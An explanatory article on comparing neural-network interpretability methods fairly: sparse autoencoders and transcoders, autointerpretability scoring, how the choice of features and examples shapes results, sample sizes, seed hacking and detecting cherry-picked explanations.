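# Comparing interpretability methods fairly: how to choose the features and the examples

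## Features, explanations and the choices behind a comparison

Interpretability research tries to explain what goes on inside a trained neural network, or why the network produced a particular output, in terms that a person can check. Papers that introduce a new method often compare it with an older one and report that the new explanations are clearer. One method applied to one large language model can yield millions of units, and a single unit may be active on thousands of passages of text, so nobody can look at all of them. Somebody has to pick some units and passages, and readers judge the method by that selection.

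### Neurons, autoencoders and transcoders

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it passes a list of numbers (a vector) through a stack of layers. Most layers contain a block of neurons called a multilayer perceptron (MLP). A neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple function to it. The result is the neuron's activation on that token.

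Neurons are the obvious units to interpret because a network is already divided into them, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A possible cause is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more properties of its data than it has neurons. It would do this by giving each property its own combination of neurons. If this hypothesis is right, the units worth examining are directions in activation space, and a single neuron usually combines several of them. Here, "feature" means any unit that a method offers for interpretation, whether a neuron or a direction, and whether or not anyone understands it.

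A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to find such directions. It turns the model's activation vector x into a longer list of feature activations f, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds x from that list. Bricken and colleagues use an encoder, a decoder and a training loss of this form:

f = ReLU(E(x − c) + b)

x̂ = Df + c

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

E and D are matrices of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The first term of the loss is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second term is the sum of the feature activations multiplied by a constant λ, so greater total activation increases the loss. Each column of D is the direction of one feature.

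An invented example with two neurons and three features shows the effect of the penalty. Let the three directions be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), let the rows of E be the same three vectors, and set c to zero and b to (−5, −5, 0). For the activation vector x = (3, 4), the encoder computes 3, 4 and 5, adds the offsets to get −2, −1 and 5, and outputs f = (0, 0, 5). The decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), a perfect reconstruction. The code (3, 4, 0) would also reconstruct x perfectly, but its activations sum to 7 instead of 5, so with λ = 0.1 its penalty is 0.7, compared with 0.5 for f. Training therefore pushes towards the code with one active feature, even though both neurons are active.

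The full set of features that one trained method yields for one place in a model is called a dictionary. The SAE that Bricken and colleagues examine most closely has a dictionary of 4,096 features for a layer of 512 neurons. A dictionary's L0 is the average number of features active on one token, and a feature's activation frequency is the share of tokens on which it is active. A feature that is almost never active is called dead, and the others are called live. Some newer designs set the sparsity directly by keeping only the k largest activations on each token, a rule known as TopK.

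Transcoders have the same two-part structure and a different job. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, train theirs to take the input of an MLP block and predict the block's output, with the loss

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where TC(x) is the transcoder's output and z its list of feature activations. If the MLP turns the input (3, 4) into (0, 2), an SAE on that input has to return (3, 4), and a transcoder has to return (0, 2). Its features thus stand in for the layer's neurons. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) puts the difference between SAEs and transcoders entirely in their inputs and outputs, but it matters for training. As *Sparse Transformer* (2026) points out, an SAE has its target in hand and needs only a sparse code for it, while a transcoder must approximate a nonlinear computation. The reconstruction errors of the two are errors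 about different things, and a smaller one does not by itself make a better method.

### From activating examples to a score

A trained dictionary is a set of unlabeled lists of numbers. To find out what a feature responds to, researchers run a large body of text through the model, collect activating examples (passages on which the feature is active) and look for what they have in common. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 for this work. Most later work on SAEs has likewise used one language model to write the description and the same model or another to test it.

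In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) first record activations over 10 million tokens of web text. For each feature, they show a language model 40 activating examples of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens emphasised, and ask for a short description. Then they give a judge model the description and other passages, and ask it where the feature is active. In their illustration, the examples include "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back", and the description is of words for directional movement, often a return or reversal. A judge with that description should accept a new passage about going back to something and reject a list of frozen pizzas and snacks. The test passages have to be new because a description can fit only the examples it came from.

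The result of such a test is an autointerpretability score, and three kinds are common:

- Simulation: the judge predicts how strongly the feature is active on every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.
- Detection: the judge reads whole passages and decides for each whether the feature is active anywhere in it.
- Fuzzing: the judge reads passages with certain tokens marked and decides whether the marks are on tokens where the feature is active.

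Detection and fuzzing can give the same description very different scores. For example, a feature might be active on the word "the" only in mathematical prose, while its description just reads "the word *the*". A judge with this description will do well at fuzzing, because the marks in the activating passages fall on "the". It will do badly at detection, because nearly every English passage contains the word, but only the mathematical ones activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues recommend using both scores for this reason.

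Papers also differ in how they calculate scores. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) reports detection as an AUC, the chance that the judge ranks a random activating passage above a random non-activating one. Guessing gives 0.5. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) uses the share of passages that the judge classifies correctly, which depends on the proportion of activating passages. If one passage in ten activates the feature, a judge that always answers "inactive" is right 90 per cent of the time.

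According to Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, a good score is evidence that a feature's description separates activating from non-activating text, but not evidence of what the feature causes in the model. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) uses a stricter working definition, under which an interpretable feature must respond reliably to a concept in the input, and changing the feature must change the same concept in the output.

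### Explanations of a single output

Other methods explain one output at a time, without interpreting the model's inner units. An attribution map shows how much each part of an input is said to have contributed to the output, for instance as coloured patches over a photograph or shading on the words of a sentence. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) describes the methods behind such maps as assigning an importance value to each input feature.

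A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, whose loan application was rejected by a lender's model. The lender, Bob, truthfully tells her that the model would have accepted her with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. He doesn't tell her that it would also have accepted her if she had identified as male, even though he has stated a preference for explanations that change as few input features as possible.

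Hinns and colleagues base their formal definition of cherry-picking on cases like this one. They use the provider's criterion to rank all the explanations that the provider's models and methods could produce for the input. An explanation is cherry-picked if the provider shows it and it does not rank first. The definition is only a real constraint if the criterion is chosen before the explanations are seen, because a provider who has already seen them can look for a respectable criterion that ranks the convenient one first. Dictionaries rarely come with an agreed ranking of their features, so they need a looser definition, in which cherry-picking means choosing features, examples or metrics because they favour a conclusion, without saying so.

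### The choices, in order

Someone who compares two methods on the features inside a model has at least seven things to settle, roughly in this order.

1. The model and the layer, including the exact place in the layer. For their comparison of interpretability, Dunefsky and colleagues use SAEs trained on the inputs of the MLP block, since a transcoder's encoder works on those same inputs.
2. The dictionary: its size, its L0, its training data and the random seed of the training run.
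3. The sampling frame, which is the list of features still eligible after all exclusions. Out of their 4,096 features Bricken and colleagues drop 168 that were active on none of 100 million examples and 292 more that were active on fewer than one in a million, which leaves 3,636.
4. The features drawn from that frame, whether by hand, by some ranking or at random.
5. The examples shown for each feature: the body of text they come from, their number and length, and the rule for selecting them.
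6. The judge, human or model, with the wording of its instructions, and whether it knows which method a feature came from.
7. The metric, and how to combine the scores of many features into one figure.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares two ways of training SAEs and states most of these choices. It uses one SAE seed from a middle layer of each of eight models. It scores the 100 most important features in each dictionary, along with 100 random live ones. One language model writes the descriptions and another applies them to unseen passages, then the two swap roles. The metric is an AUC against random inactive passages. Scoring both groups of features is sensible because the top 100 could be clear even if the dictionary's typical feature is not.

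### One feature, several sets of examples

The fifth choice is easy to underrate, so consider an invented feature that is active on 10,000 passages. Of these, 2,000 are about baking and have activations above 3, while the other 8,000 are about many different topics and have activations below 3. The left column shows the five passages with the strongest activations, and the right column shows five picked at random from all 10,000, each with its activation.

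| Five strongest | Five at random |
|---|---|
| 9.4: leave the dough to rise overnight | 5.2: roll the pastry out thinly |
| 9.1: knead for ten minutes on a floured board | 2.3: the striker rose to meet the cross |
| 8.9: a sourdough loaf with a thick crust | 1.6: return the list in sorted order |
| 8.8: brush the buns with beaten egg | 1.1: tenants must give a month's notice |
| 8.6: let the yeast foam in warm water | 0.7: Mrs Baker moved to Leeds in May |

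Anyone who sees only the left column will confidently write "baking", but most people would write nothing from the right column.

Some settings fall in between. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) contrasts quantile sampling with top sampling, which shows the ten strongest examples. Quantile sampling sorts a feature's examples by strength, splits them into ten groups of equal size and takes one from each. For the baking feature, this gives two baking passages out of ten. Bricken and colleagues instead divide the range from zero to the maximum activation into 11 intervals of equal width. For the same feature, seven of those intervals would contain only baking passages, because the strong activations, though few, cover most of the range. Both rules draw from the whole range, but they would give readers rather different impressions of the feature.

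Suppose a second method finds a feature that is active only on the 2,000 baking passages. The two features get the same score with top sampling, but the second scores much higher with random activating examples. A researcher who uses top sampling for one method and random examples for the other can produce a gap in scores between two identical features.

Random examples and strong examples can both give a true picture of a feature, because they address different questions: what it means when the feature is active at all, and what it means when it is strongly active. If a fifth of the passages are about baking and average an activation of 6, while the rest average 1.5, baking accounts for half of the total activation. Bricken and colleagues argue that large activations have larger effects on the output in their one-layer model, which is a reason to care most about getting those right. Either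 question is reasonable, but a comparison has to ask the same one of both methods.

### Existence claims and rate claims

An existence claim holds that a method finds at least one feature of a certain kind. A rate claim holds that some share of its features are of that kind. The quantity behind a rate claim is simple to write down:

rate = (features in the sampling frame that pass the test) ÷ (all features in the sampling frame)

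Joshi and colleagues would call this the estimand, the quantity that would answer the question if we could compute it exactly. When the question is which of two methods gives more interpretable features, the estimand is the difference between the two methods' rates.

A hand-picked example can establish an existence claim, however the feature was found, as long as it passes the test on fresh text. It can also refute a universal claim, since one muddled feature is enough to show that not every feature is clear. But it cannot support a rate claim, such as what share of features are clear. If one dictionary of 10,000 features has 9,000 clear ones and another has only nine, a researcher could fill a page with nine clear features from either, and the two pages would look equally good. To get a useful estimate of the rate, the researcher has to draw enough features, using a rule that doesn't depend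 on how clear they look.

Bricken and colleagues offer detailed studies of a few features, such as one for Arabic script and one for DNA sequences, as an "existence proof", and state that they picked these because they are easier to analyse. They use other features to assess separately how interpretable the typical feature is. They call the Arabic and DNA features "cherry-picked", but openly selecting features to support an existence claim is not cherry-picking by the definition above.

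Many sentences in the literature can be read as claims about either whether something happens or how often it does. "The method finds interpretable features" is true if it finds two, but most readers will take it to mean that most of the features it finds are interpretable. Attribution maps can be misread in the same way. A photograph on which the coloured patches land neatly on the dog shows that at least one such photograph exists. Printing it beside a blurry map from a rival method doesn't show how often either result occurs.

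## What a sample of features can show

Researchers have to estimate rates for a large dictionary from a sample of its features. Before drawing the sample, they have to decide which of at least three possible rates to estimate, because the choice can change which of two methods ranks higher.

### Three rates

Number a dictionary's live features from 1 to N. Let yᵢ be 1 if feature i passes the test for being interpretable and 0 if it fails, and let aᵢ be its activation frequency. Two of the rates are then

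feature rate = Σ yᵢ ÷ N

activation share = Σ aᵢyᵢ ÷ Σ aᵢ

The feature rate is the share of live features that are interpretable. The activation share is the share of activations that come from interpretable features, so a feature that is active 100 times as often counts 100 times as much.

For the matched rate, sort the features of both dictionaries into groups by some property that could distort the comparison, such as frequency, and compute the feature rate r inside each group g. Then

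matched rate = Σ w_g r_g

where the weights w_g add up to 1 and are the same for both methods. A group that is empty in either dictionary gets a weight of zero, so the matched rate only covers the range where the two dictionaries overlap.

The feature rate is useful to someone who picks features from a dictionary at random. The activation share is more useful to someone who looks up the features active on a particular token. The matched rate compares how clear the two methods' features are at the same frequency.

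Suppose method A yields 10,000 live features, 30 per cent of them interpretable, and method B yields 2,000, 60 per cent of them interpretable. A researcher who shows the best eight from each will show only interpretable features for both, because A has 3,000 to choose from and B has 1,200. A's display may even look slightly better, because a larger dictionary tends to have higher top scores even when its features are no better overall. If scores follow a bell curve, the highest of 10,000 is on average about 3.9 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 2,000 about 3.4.

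In a uniform draw, where every live feature has the same chance of being picked, B scores 60 per cent and A scores 30 per cent. But suppose also that A's interpretable features are active ten times as often as its others, while B's features are all equally frequent. If each of A's rarer features contributes one unit of activation, its 3,000 interpretable features contribute 30,000 units and its other 7,000 features contribute 7,000. Interpretable features then account for 30,000 ÷ 37,000, or 81 per cent, of A's activation. B's share is still 60 per cent, so the ranking reverses, as it would for any factor above 3.5.

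Given these figures, either method could have the higher rate of interpretable features once features are matched by frequency. If B's features are all as frequent as A's 3,000 interpretable ones, they are compared only with those 3,000, and A's rate is 100% to B's 60%. If B's features are all as rare as the rest of A's, A's rate is 0% and B's is still 60%.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
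| Live features | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Interpretable features | 3,000 | 1,200 |
| Feature rate | 30% | 60% |
| Activation share | 81% | 60% |
| Matched rate, if B's features are all frequent | 100% | 60% |
| Matched rate, if B's features are all rare | 0% | 60% |

Features in real dictionaries have more than two frequencies, so the matched results will rarely be this extreme. But the frequencies vary a lot. *Llama Scope* (2024), which describes a set of SAEs for the language model Llama-3.1-8B, reports that wider dictionaries have rarer features when the number of active features per token is fixed.

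The verdict on a feature can also be a score between 0 and 1. In *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), a judge compares each description with four active and four inactive passages. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of active passages that fit the description and the share of inactive ones that the judge correctly rejects. A description that fits everything scores 0, and one that fits all four active passages and two of the inactive ones scores 2 × 1 × 0.5 ÷ 1.5 = 0.67. The study then takes the plain average over 1,000 features, which is the feature rate with yᵢ allowed to be a fraction. An average of 0.6 could come from 600 features that score 1 and 400 that score 0, or from 1,000 that all score 0.6, so it helps to report the distribution as well.

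A sample drawn to estimate one rate can also be used to estimate another, with the right weights. The general rule is to multiply each result by its probability under the target distribution and divide by its probability under the sampling actually used. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) applies this rule to experiments that intervene on a network. A researcher who has drawn features in proportion to their frequency, aᵢ, can estimate the feature rate by multiplying each feature's result by a weight of 1 ÷ aᵢ, adding up the products, and dividing by the sum of the weights.

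### Who is left out of the denominator

All of these formulas take the list of live features as given, but studies compile that list differently. Bricken and colleagues called a feature dead only if it did not activate in 100 million examples, whereas *Llama Scope* counts a feature as inactive if it does not activate over 100,000 tokens. The length of the passages also matters. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens through a model in passages of 256 tokens and found that 15 per cent of a dictionary of 131,000 features never activated. With passages of 1,024 tokens, the length used in training, only 5 per cent never activated. If 60 features in a dictionary of 100 are interpretable and always count as live, the interpretable share of live features is 63 per cent when 95 count as live and 71 per cent when 85 do, for the same dictionary.

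Further filters can remove most of a sample. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) studied how reliably a feature activates on new text that resembles its activating examples. They drew 10,000 features from a dictionary of a million and kept only the 2,061 that had at least 15 activating examples in 2 million tokens and remained active on at least 90 per cent of them after the examples were shortened.

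Of the features that passed the filters, 1,347 (65 per cent) had an autointerpretability score of at least 0.9. Among the 10,000 features originally drawn, the share could be anything from 13 per cent, if every excluded feature would have scored below 0.9, to 93 per cent, if none would have. Tian and colleagues don't claim a rate for the whole dictionary, and they warn that their filters favour common and simple features.

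The filters also remove a larger share of features from larger dictionaries. In one family of SAEs, they removed 51 per cent of the features at a width of 65,000 and 79 per cent at a width of a million. The remaining features had an average sensitivity of 0.92 to 0.94 in the smaller dictionaries and 0.85 to 0.87 in the larger ones. If the excluded features are less sensitive than the rest, the true gap in sensitivity is probably wider. Tian and colleagues report that the gap persists after they control for frequency, so larger dictionaries also score lower on a version of the matched rate.

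### How many features to draw

With n features drawn at random from each of two dictionaries, the 95 per cent interval on the difference between their rates is roughly

(p_A − p_B) ± 1.96 × √[p_A(1 − p_A)/n + p_B(1 − p_B)/n]

where p_A and p_B are the rates in the samples. With 50 features per method and rates near 70 per cent, this comes to about 18 points either way. A study that finds 38 good features out of 50 for one method and 32 out of 50 for the other has measured a lead of 12 points, with an interval from −6 to 30. It can't tell which method is better.

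*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) advises calculating the sample size before the study, starting from the smallest difference that would matter. For a test at the usual 5 per cent level with 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, the calculation is

n per method = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] ÷ (p_A − p_B)²

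Detecting a difference between 70 and 80 per cent takes about 290 features per method (7.84 × 0.37 ÷ 0.01). With 50 per method, that difference would go undetected nearly four times out of five. Detecting a difference between 70 and 75 per cent takes about 1,250 per method.

The size of the dictionary hardly affects the precision of the estimate. A random sample of 290 features from a million gives about as precise an estimate as 290 from 10,000. Collecting more ratings per feature doesn't make up for having few features. If 20 people rate each of 50 features, the study has 1,000 ratings, but its result still depends on which 50 features were drawn.

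A small random sample can still be informative when the result is lopsided. If eight randomly drawn features are all clear, it is hard to believe that only 68 per cent or fewer of all the features are clear, because the chance of drawing eight clear ones would then be less than 5 per cent. Eight features chosen as the best of thousands would not support this conclusion.

If two methods apply to the same features, pairing their scores by feature can greatly reduce the number of features needed to compare them. *SAEExplainer* (2026) presents a model trained to write feature descriptions and compares its scores with those of other methods, feature by feature. Some features are hard for every method to describe, and taking differences removes that shared difficulty. If two methods' scores are equally variable and correlate at 0.8, a paired comparison needs only a fifth as many features per method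 as a comparison on separate samples, for the same precision. Features from two different dictionaries don't match up naturally, so comparisons of dictionaries usually can't be paired.

The interval above also assumes that the researcher fixed n in advance. Someone who checks the result at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant one will find a difference between equally good methods about 14 per cent of the time, instead of 5. Asiaee proposes intervals that hold at every sample size at once, so that it's safe to stop at any point. The simplest of them gives a single rate a margin of

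√[ln(2/δₙ) ÷ 2n], with δₙ = 6δ ÷ (π²n²)

where δ is 0.05 for 95 per cent confidence. For 50 features this is 35 points either way, compared with 19 for the corresponding bound with a fixed n. A more elaborate version needed 10 to 30 times fewer trials in Asiaee's experiments. It gains most when scores vary little, though, and yes-or-no verdicts with a rate near 70 per cent vary a great deal.

Intervals can also be too narrow when a few cases dominate the estimate. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) resampled documents to get 95 per cent intervals for several quantities. In a simulation with independent samples, the intervals contained the true value 94.5 to 95.5 per cent of the time. That figure fell well below 95 when rare documents had a large influence. The activation share seems vulnerable to a similar problem, since a few very frequent features can account for much of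 it.

Finally, features from one dictionary are a sample of that dictionary, but a claim about a method covers every dictionary the method might have produced. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, often fewer than half of an SAE's features recur when researchers retrain it with another random seed. Suppose the feature rate varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 4 points. A comparison of one dictionary per method then has a margin of error of about 11 points from this variation alone, even if researchers rate every feature. The only way to reduce this error is to train more dictionaries.

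### Drawing again

Random sampling protects against selection only if the researcher accepts the first sample. Take a dictionary with a feature rate of 30 per cent and a display of five randomly drawn features. The chance that at least four of them are good is

5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ = 0.031

or 3 per cent. In 20 draws, the chance of getting such a display at least once is 1 − 0.969²⁰, or 47 per cent. Anyone prepared to change the seed 20 times can show four good features out of five nearly half the time, and can truthfully say that a random number generator picked them.

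Picking the best of several samples inflates the rate less when the samples are larger. The best of 20 samples of 50 features from the same dictionary would have a rate of about 42 per cent on average, compared with about 35 per cent for the best of 20 samples of 290 features.

In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) measured the corresponding effect for predictive models on 2,047 tabular datasets. Reporting the best of ten random seeds raised the AUC by 0.045 on average and inflated the result on 92 per cent of the datasets. The effect had disappeared by 5,000 rows. Although this work did not study interpretability, the mechanism is the same. Picking the best of several noisy results favours those that are high by chance, and chance differences shrink as the sample grows.

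Researchers can select flattering examples without intending to mislead. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) uses "seed hacking" to mean deliberately choosing random seeds that make a new method look good. But *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021), a study of computer vision, suggests that researchers may search for a lucky seed inadvertently by tweaking their model. The same could easily happen with a figure of example features if a researcher reruns the script after each bug fix, gets a different figure each time, and stops fixing things once the figure looks right.

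The remedy is to fix the random seed, the sampling frame and the number of features to draw before anyone sees a feature. *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) counts using a single fixed seed among the risky practices it found in more than half of 85 articles on language processing, but its warnings concern training seeds. Training with one seed produces one network and hides how much networks vary. A sampling seed only determines which features are examined, and with a reasonably large sample the results should vary little from seed to seed.

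### Whether an auditor can tell

Printing the seed afterwards isn't enough, because readers can't know whether it was the first one tried. Hinns and colleagues study this difficulty for counterfactual explanations. By their definition, a provider cherry-picks by showing any explanation other than the one its own criterion ranks first. In slightly simplified notation, with an input x, a set F of models and a set M of explanation methods, the candidates form the admissible space

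E(x) = { m(f, x) : f ∈ F, m ∈ M }

A utility function u ranks the explanations, with a fixed rule for ties, and a reported explanation e is cherry-picked if rank(e) > 1. If a method involves chance, each random seed counts as a separate method, so each extra run can enlarge the admissible space.

A provider can easily get round this by choosing the criterion after the explanation. In a worked example with five explanations for a rejected loan, the one with the fewest changes alters the applicant's income and gender. The lender prefers one that alters her income, job and age. That explanation makes three changes instead of two, but it has the smallest distance on rescaled features, at 1.025 against 1.044. The lender could then announce distance as its criterion. Hinns and colleagues call this omittance, because it leaves out the criterion that guided the choice.

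One experiment tested what an auditor could detect, using the Adult dataset of census records, a random forest and an explanation method called DiCE, run with ten seeds. The provider secretly avoided explanations that changed sex, relationship or marital status. The auditor had all the code and seeds. When the provider claimed to rank explanations by distance, the auditor could refute the claim by finding better ones among the ten candidates. When the provider claimed to rank them by the number of changes instead, the auditor found no discrepancies in the first ten cases and eight in the first 100. If 8 per cent of cases typically show a discrepancy, an audit of ten random cases will miss the deception 43 per cent of the time, and the auditor would need 36 cases for a 95 per cent chance of catching it.

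An auditor without the seeds has to rely on averages, which were little help. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs. One run in each pair could change any input feature, and the other could not change the sensitive ones. In 25 of the pairs, the restricted run made fewer changes, although it would be expected to need more. DiCE stops at the first explanation that works, and in these pairs the restriction happened to prevent unnecessary changes.

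Cherry-picking is provably undetectable to someone who sees only the explanations, if there are no limits on the models, methods or utility function. Limits on the model can help detect it in special cases. For example, if a lender claims to use a linear model, but its explanations imply a rule that no linear model can represent, something in the lender's report must be false.

This evidence comes from one dataset and mostly one family of explanation methods, and the auditor only compares quality scores. An auditor who can query the model can test it more directly by changing only an applicant's sex and seeing whether the decision changes. That could expose the hidden dependence, though it wouldn't prove how the provider chose its explanations.

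One better explanation is enough to prove cherry-picking, but ruling it out requires checking every admissible explanation, including those from undisclosed runs. The same doubt applies to a display of five features. Even if a reader reruns the published seed and gets the same five, the researchers may have made 19 earlier draws. Hinns and colleagues therefore put more trust in rules set beforehand, such as declaring seeds in advance or averaging over several seeds.

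### Features picked out of thousands

Many papers search a dictionary for features related to something of interest and report the ones they find, rather than sampling features. If the search covers enough features, some will appear related by chance. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested 24,576 SAE features of the small language model GPT-2 for a correlation with correctness labels. Even if no feature had any relation to the labels, about 1,230 would show a significant correlation at the usual 5 per cent level.

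The study therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests to keep the chance of any false finding at or below 5 per cent. This lowered the threshold to 2 × 10⁻⁶, and 307 features passed. None explained more than 6 per cent of the variance in the labels, so a feature can pass a very strict significance test and still be a weak predictor.

Even a few tests need a correction for multiple comparisons. *SAEExplainer* compares its model with two alternatives on three metrics each, so there are six tests and the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0083. Of the three gains over descriptions written by GPT-5, only one meets that threshold (p = 0.0014). Another is significant only at the uncorrected level of 0.05 (p = 0.0464), and the third, a gain of 6 points, is not significant at either level (p = 0.0584).

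When many features may have real effects, researchers often instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among the selected features. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the kth value is at most qk/m, where q is the tolerated rate. It then selects the features with the k smallest p-values. With 24,576 tests and q = 0.1, the 307th p-value only has to be below 0.00125, a threshold about 600 times more lenient than Bonferroni's. The procedure is guaranteed to control the rate if the tests are independent or have certain kinds of positive dependence, but the features of one dictionary can be correlated in complicated ways.

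Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, uses knockoffs, which take these correlations into account. For each feature, the procedure generates an artificial partner that mimics the feature's correlations with all the others but owes nothing to the labels. A regression then predicts the labels from the real and artificial features together. With β as the coefficient of a real feature and β̃ as that of its partner, each feature gets the statistic

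W = |β| − |β̃|

If a feature is irrelevant, its partner has the same chance of getting the larger coefficient, so W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features with W at or below −t is thus a rough count of the irrelevant features with W at or above t. The procedure selects every feature with W at or above the smallest t that satisfies

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) ÷ (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

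Enkhbayar applied this to the language model Pythia-70M and 4,096 sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. The SAE has 32,768 features, but estimating their correlations requires more sentences than features, so the analysis used only the 512 features with the highest average activation. With q = 0.1, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 features passed. The inequality holds only if at most 11 features had a W of −0.158 or less.

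Enkhbayar concludes from this that about 25 per cent of the 512 features carry information about sentiment and that the other 75 per cent are noise or spurious correlations. The second conclusion doesn't follow. A feature can miss the threshold because 4,096 sentences are too few to detect its effect. It can also miss because the knockoff test checks whether a feature adds information about sentiment that the other features don't provide. If two features carry the same information, the test may select neither.

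Even the list of 129 depends on an assumption that SAE features don't meet. The guarantee requires artificial partners with the right joint distribution. Enkhbayar draws them from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, but SAE activations are never negative and are usually zero on most tokens. Enkhbayar claims in one place to make no assumption of normality, but states in the abstract that the guarantee rests on a Gaussian surrogate. A run with shuffled labels, in which every selected feature would be a mistake, would have shown how much this matters, but Enkhbayar reports none. If the guarantee holds, it still limits only the average share of false findings over many repetitions, so it doesn't support the paper's claim that at most 10 per cent of these 129 are false.

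The selected features' average W is 5.4 times the average size of W among the rest, which the paper also presents as a sign of real signal. The 129 selected features may well be mostly genuine, but this ratio is weak evidence for it because the procedure selected them for their high W. If W were pure noise with a bell-curve distribution, the same ratio for the top quarter would still be about 2.

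A list of features with few false findings still shows only associations, and some analyses find associations in random networks too. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) point out in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that controlling selection errors does not show what happens when someone intervenes on a feature. In their example, a model continues the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" with a probability of 0.349. Switching off the feature ranked first by association hardly changes this probability, but switching off the feature ranked 23rd raises it to 0.403.

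Guo and colleagues say they chose this example after the fact, and they support it with results for four models. When they switched off single features, a regression on the activations predicted the direction of the effect correctly in 17 to 35 per cent of cases, while the model's gradients did so in 91 to 97 per cent. They selected features on 7,063 prompts and measured the effects on 1,755 others. Without this split, a feature selected because it scored high by chance would keep that score in the results.

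## How published studies choose their examples

A statistical screen at least leaves a record of the features it rejected. In many papers, the researchers use no such screen and instead look through features or attribution maps and print a few that they find convincing. Reviewers can count these papers fairly easily, but they will find it much harder to tell whether the printed examples were typical, because researchers who leave out their failures usually also leave out the number of attempts.

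### Early criticism

Morcos and Leavitt (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argued that the field relied too heavily on intuition. They said researchers too often fail to check that a method reflects meaningful properties of the model, or that the examples shown represent the phenomenon they illustrate. They also warned that looking through visualisations can lead to cherry-picking, "intentionally or unintentionally", and compared this practice to a Rorschach test, in which people see in an inkblot what they already had in mind.

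Even an "optimal" example can be far from typical. Morcos and Leavitt borrow the example of a neuron that responds to images of random noise, like television static. A program that searches for the best possible image for this neuron may return a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the images the neuron responds to most strongly.

Morcos and Leavitt also regard proof of existence as a weak result. Suppose a researcher predicts that if selective neurons matter to a network, we should be able to find some. The prediction is testable, but such neurons could arise by chance or do nothing. For example, one well-known neuron in a language model tracked the sentiment of the text, but Morcos and Leavitt cite later work in which removing it had minimal impact on the network's ability to detect sentiment. A stronger prediction is that removing a neuron selective for curves will reduce accuracy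 on round objects, and by more if the neuron is more selective.

The paper's evidence is two case studies, one on attribution maps and one on single neurons, chosen because both illustrate the problem. They show that appealing examples misled researchers in two popular areas, but they can't show how common the practice was.

Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than 300 works, mostly on the inner parts of neural networks, in *Toward Transparent AI*, and wrote that "Cherry-picking is harmful and pervasive." It leads readers to overestimate a method, and the review cites a dozen works in which some method performed well only on a fraction of examples. It may also push the field towards methods that explain only simple things well. If researchers judge methods by their best cases, a method that can only describe single neurons may look as good as one that can describe any combination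 of neurons, although the second is strictly more general.

Räuker and colleagues therefore want researchers to test methods on tasks drawn at random, or on tasks that an adversary has picked to make the method fail. Random tasks are better for estimating how often a method works, because tasks picked to make it fail are as unrepresentative as tasks picked to make it look good.

They judged cherry-picking to be "pervasive" after reading a great deal of the literature. But they don't say how many of the 300 works cherry-picked, or how they would test for it, so nobody can use the passage to check whether practice has improved.

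### Counting papers that rely on examples

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) covers 606 papers from twelve major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of these, 312 introduced a method for explaining models. One in three of the 312, or roughly 100 papers, evaluated the method only with anecdotal evidence, meaning individual examples that look reasonable. One in five evaluated it with users.

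These papers came from a structured search rather than a critic's memory, so the one-in-three figure is a proper estimate of a rate. But it only covers work up to 2020, before SAEs became popular for language models, and mostly methods that explain single predictions.

The count measures how often readers had only examples to go on. It doesn't measure how often papers cherry-pick, because a paper with nothing but examples could have drawn them at random, and a paper with many metrics could still print only its six best heatmaps.

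*Unifying VXAI*, a more recent review by Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), concludes that researchers still seldom evaluate explanations systematically, and warns that inspecting a few examples is not a reliable basis for comparing methods across studies. Its results can't be used to update the one-in-three figure, because the review included only publications that introduce or use evaluation metrics, 362 in total.

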